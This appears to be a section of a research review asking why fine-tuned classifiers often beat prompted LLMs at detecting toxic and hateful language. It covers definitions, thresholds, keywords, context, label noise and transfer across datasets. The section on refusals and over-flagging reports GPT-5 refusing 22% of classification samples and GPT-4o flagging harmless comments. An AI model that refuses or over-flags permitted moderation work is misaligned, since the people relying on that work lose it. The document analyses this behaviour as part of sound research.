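Fine-tuned models usually do better than prompted ones on new texts from the same dataset. Fine-tuning may teach a model unwritten labelling rules or how much to flag, or let it exploit keywords that happen to go with toxic labels in that dataset. The prompted LLM may also reason poorly about social situations, lack context that the annotators had, or respond too cautiously to offensive text because of its safety training. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they predict different results.

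### Definitions in the prompt

If LLMs lose because they don't know a dataset's rules, adding its definition of hate speech to the prompt should help, and should help more than another dataset's definition. The experiment in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* tested this. The researchers broke 20 existing definitions into 14 elements, such as the target, a list of protected characteristics and exceptions for remarks that are merely offensive. They then built new definitions from these elements, keeping the wording of each element constant, and gave them to three small LLMs. The test texts came from HateCheck, Measuring Hate Speech and Learning from the Worst, a collection of difficult examples that people wrote to challenge a classifier. These are the macro-F1 scores:

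| | No definition | The dataset's own definition | Best of 18 definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, HateCheck | 84.8 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, Learning from the Worst | 72.1 | 73.9 | 74.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, Measuring Hate Speech | 75.9 | 74.2 | 74.7 |
| Mistral 7B, HateCheck | 78.6 | 75.1 | 81.7 |
| Mistral 7B, Learning from the Worst | 56.1 | 53.8 | 62.2 |
| Mistral 7B, Measuring Hate Speech | 79.1 | 77.1 | 78.2 |
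| Flan-T5 XL, HateCheck | 72.2 | 76.0 | 76.3 |
| Flan-T5 XL, Learning from the Worst | 61.0 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
| Flan-T5 XL, Measuring Hate Speech | 74.2 | 74.8 | 75.5 |

The dataset's own definition lowered the score in five of the nine cases. Even the best definition, which the researchers could identify only from the test results, added at most six points. The researchers suspect that contamination explains Llama 3's high score on HateCheck without a definition, but that wouldn't explain Mistral's losses.

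The wording of a definition can matter as much as its content. The official definition for Measuring Hate Speech has the same elements as the researchers' basic definition, but Llama 3 scored 74.2 with one and 70.7 with the other. Most differences between definitions were no larger than that.

Individual prompt elements had some of the expected effects. When the prompt explained that offensive remarks about someone's personality or opinions aren't hate speech, Mistral's error rate on misleading but harmless HateCheck sentences fell from 35% to 23%. But its error rate on hate speech with disguised spellings rose from 21% to 29%, so the exception seems to have made the model more lenient in general.

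Prompts based on the full annotation guidelines don't close the gap either. Mármol-Romero and colleagues used such prompts in Spanish, and fine-tuning the same LLM still added 21 points. This suggests that LLMs need more than the written rules, possibly because annotators also follow rules that the guidelines leave out.

If unwritten rules matter, the gap should be wider for categories that are peculiar to one dataset. Edman and colleagues' results fit this prediction. Qwen3-4B, trained on each task's dataset, beat a prompted GPT-5-mini by an average of 2 points on five yes-or-no tasks and 13 points on five tasks with several categories. Its largest lead was 28 points on HateXplain, where a model has to separate hate speech from merely offensive posts. GPT-5-mini received the category names but not their definitions, so written definitions might have closed some of this gap.

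### Whether trained models follow the definition

In *DefVerify*, Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024) asked whether a model trained on a dataset follows that dataset's published definition. They fine-tuned two encoders on each of six English datasets, with five training runs per combination. From the definitions they worked out what each model should flag, for example whether stereotypes count and whether men or white people can be targets. They then tested the models on HateCheck, to which they added sentences about men and white people and sentences that were offensive but not hateful. They expected at least 80% accuracy on everything a definition covered, because the sentences are simple.

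Only the models trained on Learning from the Worst did well on most of HateCheck, and some of the people who made that dataset also made HateCheck. Models trained on HateXplain missed much of the hate speech, though they improved when the researchers removed the "offensive" category from the training data. Models trained on a dataset of racist and sexist tweets mostly classified attacks on Black people as sexist. The word "black" occurred in only 64 of that dataset's training tweets, and annotators had labelled 11 of those as racist.

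A fine-tuned encoder's high score on its own dataset is therefore poor evidence that it has learned the definition. It may have learned the standard the annotators actually applied, or accidental patterns in the sample. Some of the failures on HateCheck may also come from poor transfer, since its short sentences don't look much like tweets.

Khurana and colleagues also tested each model on the other datasets. Models did not transfer better between datasets with similar definitions. Similar definitions would probably have helped if annotators had applied them consistently. A platform that chooses a training set by its definition may therefore not get the performance it expects.

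### How much to flag

Another possibility is that a prompted LLM ranks texts by toxicity about as well as a trained model but sets the cutoff for toxicity in the wrong place. If so, a few labelled texts should be enough for it to perform about as well as the trained model.

*Label-aware Hard Negative Sampling Strategies with Momentum Contrastive Learning* (2024) tested Llama 3 8B and Claude 3 Haiku on implicit hate speech. Their F1 scores were 16 to 38 without worked examples and 68 to 73 with one hateful and one harmless example. Two examples are hardly enough to teach a model the annotators' rules, but the models may have learned from them roughly how strict to be or what kind of answer to give. The experiment doesn't separate these effects.

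However, LLMs do not all err in the same direction. On TRuST, every model that Atil and colleagues prompted without asking for written reasoning had higher recall than precision, as did the fine-tuned encoders. In Spanish and Chinese, the prompted models missed too much. In the definition experiment, Llama 3 tended to raise false alarms and Mistral tended to miss hate speech, even on the same texts. A general correction, such as instructing every LLM to flag less, would therefore help some models and harm others.

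The mix of toxic and harmless training texts also affects how much a trained model flags. Khurana and colleagues retrained their model for Learning from the Worst twice, once on a smaller set and once on a set with fewer hateful texts. Only the second change greatly reduced the share of hateful texts the model caught in other datasets. A model that had learned to flag less would catch fewer of them even if it ranked texts just as well.

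Changing the threshold cannot fix a poor ranking. On Civil Comments, Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed with the crowd far less than DistilBERT did, even when both flagged as many comments as the crowd. On HateXplain, the eight zero-shot LLMs that Girón and colleagues tested had AUCs between 0.53 and 0.66, too low for any threshold to give good results.

Those AUCs may make the LLMs look worse than they are. The researchers had each LLM write a short justification, then scored the text using the model's probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The answer usually follows from the justification, so most scores were probably close to 0 or 1. An AUC from such scores measures little more than the yes-or-no answers, which depend on how strict the model is. Reading the probabilities before the justification would show how much of the weakness comes from poor ranking.

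### Keywords and topics

A model that relies on keywords should do well on the dataset it was trained on and make predictable mistakes elsewhere. Khurana and colleagues found a likely example when they searched the training texts of Learning from the Worst. Of the 1,140 texts containing "white", 746 (65%) were labelled hateful, and many of those claimed that white people were superior. The trained models flagged attacks on white people as hate speech, although the dataset's definition excludes them. They did not flag attacks on men, and only 46% of the training texts containing "man" were labelled hateful.

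The models had probably linked the word "white" with hate speech without learning who was attacking whom. A keyword search can't prove this. A stronger test would replace "white" with another word in half of the hateful training texts, retrain the model and check whether it raised fewer false alarms.

When Mármol-Romero and colleagues replaced names with placeholders, the encoder lost only one point on the two-way task, so names explain very little of its lead over prompted LLMs in Spanish. Slurs, slang and recurring topics could explain more, but the researchers did not remove them.

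### Social reasoning

Atil and colleagues suggest that LLMs are weak at social reasoning, because written reasoning did not help the models detect toxicity on TRuST and their accuracy was low for some social groups.

This explanation does not fit the encoder results well. BERT and RoBERTa are far smaller than GPT-4o and do no written reasoning, yet they did at least as well on this task. If the task mainly required understanding social situations, a model with 110 million weights would be unlikely to match or beat GPT-4o. The encoders' accuracy also varied between groups.

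Fine-tuning results are also hard to reconcile with it. The 21-point gain in Spanish required only about 3,000 training comments, which is little text for acquiring social understanding but could be enough to learn how strict three annotators were. On Civil Comments, DistilBERT agreed with the crowd better than a single human rater did. The rater presumably understood social situations better, but DistilBERT had learned the crowd's average judgement.

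The chain-of-thought results show that reasoning can make detection worse. It lowered recall by 14 points for GPT-4o and 16 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while precision rose by only three points and one point, respectively. The models flagged fewer texts and also became worse at separating toxic texts from harmless ones. Perhaps a model that reasons at length finds an innocent reading for almost any text. Atil and colleagues acknowledge that they did little prompt engineering, and their prompt omitted sexual harassment, an omission that reasoning could not make up for.

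Some texts do require social or cultural knowledge, such as the Chinese remark about an emperor's downfall, and LLMs may well fail on them. But this would explain the gap only if trained models handled the same texts better.

One way to test the explanation would be to give new human annotators only the LLM's prompt. If they matched the TRuST labels no better than GPT-4o did, its shortfall would come from lacking the students' training and habits. If they did much better, weak social reasoning would be a more likely explanation.

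### Missing context

Annotators sometimes have context that the model isn't given. For *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages*, Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic (2025) collected 4,500 Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian comments on 15 YouTube and TikTok videos. They knew the videos and labelled the comments themselves. They then prompted four LLMs with each comment twice, once alone and once with a short description of the video.

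None of the four LLMs at first flagged the comment "Why did they elect a sick person?" as toxic, but all four did when the description mentioned a politician struggling through an interview.

The researchers report that context raised recall by 0.12 on average, though their published counts give 0.14. False alarms also rose, so context may have made the models stricter without making them better at telling toxic comments from harmless ones. The measure *d*′ from signal detection theory can separate these effects:

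*d*′ = *z*(recall) − *z*(false-positive rate)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. If the scores of toxic and harmless comments follow two bell curves of equal width, moving the threshold changes recall and false alarms but leaves *d*′ the same. The figures below show each measure without and with context:

| | Recall | False-positive rate | *d*′ |
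|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.65 → 0.79 | 0.15 → 0.21 | 1.41 → 1.61 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.58 → 0.69 | 0.04 → 0.05 | 1.97 → 2.17 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.60 → 0.79 | 0.09 → 0.14 | 1.60 → 1.88 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.52 → 0.63 | 0.04 → 0.08 | 1.82 → 1.76 |

Three of the models got better at telling the comments apart, while Claude 3 Opus mostly just flagged more of them. Context therefore gave most of the models useful information, but some of the gain in recall came from flagging comments more readily.

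Context can also mislead the models. A football fan joked that a player deserved veteran status for a foul that had stopped a counter-attack, and two of the models flagged the joke only when given the description. Another description left out a TikToker's hairstyle, which was the subject of several comments. The researchers wrote the descriptions by hand, and automatic summaries could be less useful.

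The experiment included no trained model, so it doesn't show how much of the usual gap is due to missing context. A fine-tuned encoder that sees only the comment also lacks the context, but it can learn some of it from training comments on the same videos. If other comments about the politician's health were labelled toxic, the encoder could learn that "sick" is an insult there. To remove this advantage, researchers could put all of a video's comments in either the training set or the test set.

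Missing context cannot explain RoBERTa's lead over GPT-4o on TRuST, because the annotators there had no information about the author or the audience either.

### Refusals and over-flagging

Developers train LLMs not to produce harmful content, and this can interfere with classifying it. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) reports that GPT-5 refused to process 22% of the samples in a test on detecting hateful posts that combine images and text. Some of these samples satirized or condemned hate. Others were hateful, and the model declined in order to avoid generating hate speech.

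Refusals can greatly lower a model's accuracy. If a model correctly classifies 85% of the posts it answers and refusals count as errors, its accuracy is 66% with a refusal rate of 22% and 79% with a rate of 6.5%. The lower rate came from a system in which one LLM role argues for a harmless reading and the prompts present the task as judging content. A fine-tuned classifier avoids this problem because it always returns a score.

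Over-flagging is a separate problem. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on about 78,000 comments that annotators of three datasets had considered harmless. About half of its false alarms were on comments with no offensive terms. But only about 16% of the comments contained such terms, so a false alarm was roughly five times as likely on a comment with an offensive term as on one without.

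Not all of these were clear mistakes. One of the datasets labels only hate speech, so an insult to a single person counts as harmless there. An LLM that classifies the insult as toxic is applying a broader category than the annotators did.

The researchers also looked for causes of false alarms other than offensive words. They took short comments that a model had wrongly flagged and asked the same model who was likely to have written each one, and in what situation. All three models in this part of the study tended to describe situations involving debates, conspiracies and politics more for these comments than for those they had correctly passed. Adding a topic cue before a comment also changed the false-alarm rate. Without context, GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged "Yes you are", which is hostile in a quarrel but kind in reply to "I'm not good enough". Some over-flagging may therefore also result from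 missing context, when the model treats a comment as part of an argument that never took place.

It is less clear whether safety training causes over-flagging. Wang and colleagues compared eleven LLMs on Civil Comments and found that the commercial models raised fewer false alarms than the open ones, and that larger models raised fewer than smaller ones of the same kind. The commercial models have probably had at least as much safety training as the open ones, so over-flagging does not seem to simply increase with safety training. But the commercial and open models differ in many other ways, so a proper test would compare the same model before and after safety training.

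### How many labels a small model needs

A learning curve shows how a model's score rises with the number of training examples. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, used such curves to find the point at which a fine-tuned BERT or RoBERTa overtakes the best of several prompted LLMs. None of their eight datasets is about toxic language, but four have yes-or-no labels, as toxicity detection does:

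| Task | Labels needed to beat zero-shot prompting | Labels needed to beat prompting with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 350 | 9,000 |
| Same meaning or not | 350 | 375 |
| Grammatical or not | 350 | 500 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 4,250 | 5,000 |
| Four tasks with 4 to 14 categories | 30 to 40 | 50 to 300 |

The paper's average of 100 labels is therefore too low for most yes-or-no tasks. These break-even points are also based on average scores. Results with little training data vary a lot between runs, and Pecher and colleagues found that a developer who wants to be fairly sure of beating the LLM typically needs two to three times as many labels, such as 900 instead of 350 for sentiment. The LLMs date from 2024 or earlier, and better ones would raise the break-even points.

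The Danish experiment fits this range, since its encoders had at most about 2,600 training comments and did worse than the best prompts. TRuST fits less well. If having many categories makes prompting harder, a fine-tuned model should need few labels to beat prompting at naming one of 24 target groups, but even with 10,000 labels BERT had no clear lead over GPT-4o.

The researchers also fine-tuned LLMs, which needed only ten labelled examples to come close to the scores they reached with the full training data. Ten examples could teach a model the format of the answer and the rough boundary between labels, but not many unwritten rules. Sentiment and grammar probably involve fewer such rules than toxicity does, so a toxicity model may need more examples.

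*Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages* (2022) reports experiments with encoders trained on samples of different sizes in Arabic, Spanish, Hindi, Portuguese and Italian. A small amount of data in the target language was enough for good results on texts from the same dataset, and adding more helped much less. Training on English beforehand reduced the amount of labelled data needed in the target language.

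*AfriHate* (2025) directly compares fine-tuning and prompting with very few examples, averaging results over 15 African languages. SetFit, a method for fine-tuning small encoders on a few examples, had a macro-F1 of 43 with 5 examples, 46 with 10 and 53 with 20. Mistral 7B scored 13 with no examples, 39 with 5 and 41 with 10. Most of Mistral's gain came from the first five examples, while SetFit was still improving at 20. The comparison favours SetFit because this version of Mistral dates from 2023 and was probably trained on little text in these languages. *AfriHate* also notes that prompting may catch hate speech better than fine-tuning in languages such as Yorùbá, where the training data has few hateful examples.

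None of these curves compares an encoder with a leading 2026 LLM on toxic language. TRuST's training set would be large enough for such a test. Researchers could train RoBERTa on 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 texts from that set, repeat each run with different samples, and compare the scores with those of current LLMs on the same test texts.

### Noisy and disputed labels

Systematic errors in the test labels favour the fine-tuned model, because it can learn to repeat them from its training data. Random errors lower every model's score about equally, since no model can predict them.

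Random errors in the training labels put the fine-tuned model at a disadvantage. In the Measuring Hate Speech dataset, Khurana and colleagues found one comment calling men trash that was labelled hateful and two similar comments that were labelled non-hateful. An encoder can't learn a consistent rule from these labels, whereas a zero-shot LLM isn't trained on them.

Girón and colleagues argue that their ten-question checklist resists such noise because the LLM answers the questions without access to the dataset's labels. This is reasonable, though the decision tree that uses the answers is still trained on those labels. Their evidence is five selected comments. Annotators had labelled one of them non-hateful although it combined a racial slur with a demeaning stereotype, and the checklist flagged it. The tree's confidence was only between 0.51 and 0.60 for all five. For one comment, the paper's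 text describes the human label as positive, but the table lists it as negative.

A controlled experiment would introduce errors into the training labels. Researchers could reverse a random 10% of the labels in one version of the training set and, in another, relabel every attack on one group as harmless. They would retrain the encoder, the fine-tuned LLM and the checklist's tree on each version, then test them on examples with carefully checked labels. The random errors should have a limited effect if the training set is large, but the models should reproduce the systematic errors in their predictions.

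A simpler test is to measure a fine-tuned model's lead over a prompted LLM separately on posts where annotators agreed and posts where they disagreed. If training mainly teaches the model how annotators settle doubtful cases, its lead should be larger on the disputed posts. Researchers could run this test on HateXplain, whose individual annotator labels are public.

### Which advantages survive a change of dataset

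The explanations differ in what they predict when a trained model moves to texts from another source:

| If the trained model leads because | On a new dataset, the lead should |
|---|---|
| it learned unwritten labelling rules | disappear, unless the new annotators follow similar rules |
| it learned how much to flag | shrink or disappear, but return with a new threshold |
| it learned keywords and topics | disappear, or turn into a deficit |
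| training made up for weak social reasoning | mostly survive |
| it picked up context from the training texts | disappear when the videos, people or events change |
| the LLM refuses or over-flags | survive, as long as the same LLM has the same problem there |

The cross-dataset results of Girón and colleagues allow a rough check of the explanations based on labelling rules, keywords and context, which predict that a fine-tuned model will lose its lead when tested on a dataset it wasn't trained on. Across the three datasets they used for training, zero-shot Gemma 3 27B had an average AUC of 0.70. BERT averaged 0.86 when trained and tested on the same dataset, but 0.70 when trained on one of the other two, so its whole lead disappeared. A wrong threshold can't explain the drop, because AUC doesn't depend on a threshold.

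The AUC of fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B fell only from 0.93 to 0.84. About three-fifths of its gain over zero-shot prompting survived, so training must have improved it in a way that is useful beyond one dataset. The LLM may have learned a better general concept of hate speech, or just a better way to turn information it already had into a score. The way the researchers read the probabilities may have made the zero-shot AUCs too low, in which case the surviving share is smaller.

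Edman and colleagues' results look similar, although they used a different LLM and measured F1. On yes-or-no tasks, training Qwen3-4B on other datasets improved F1 about three-fifths as much as training on the test dataset's own texts. Across all 17 tasks, many of which use categories or conventions specific to one dataset, it improved F1 only about a third as much.
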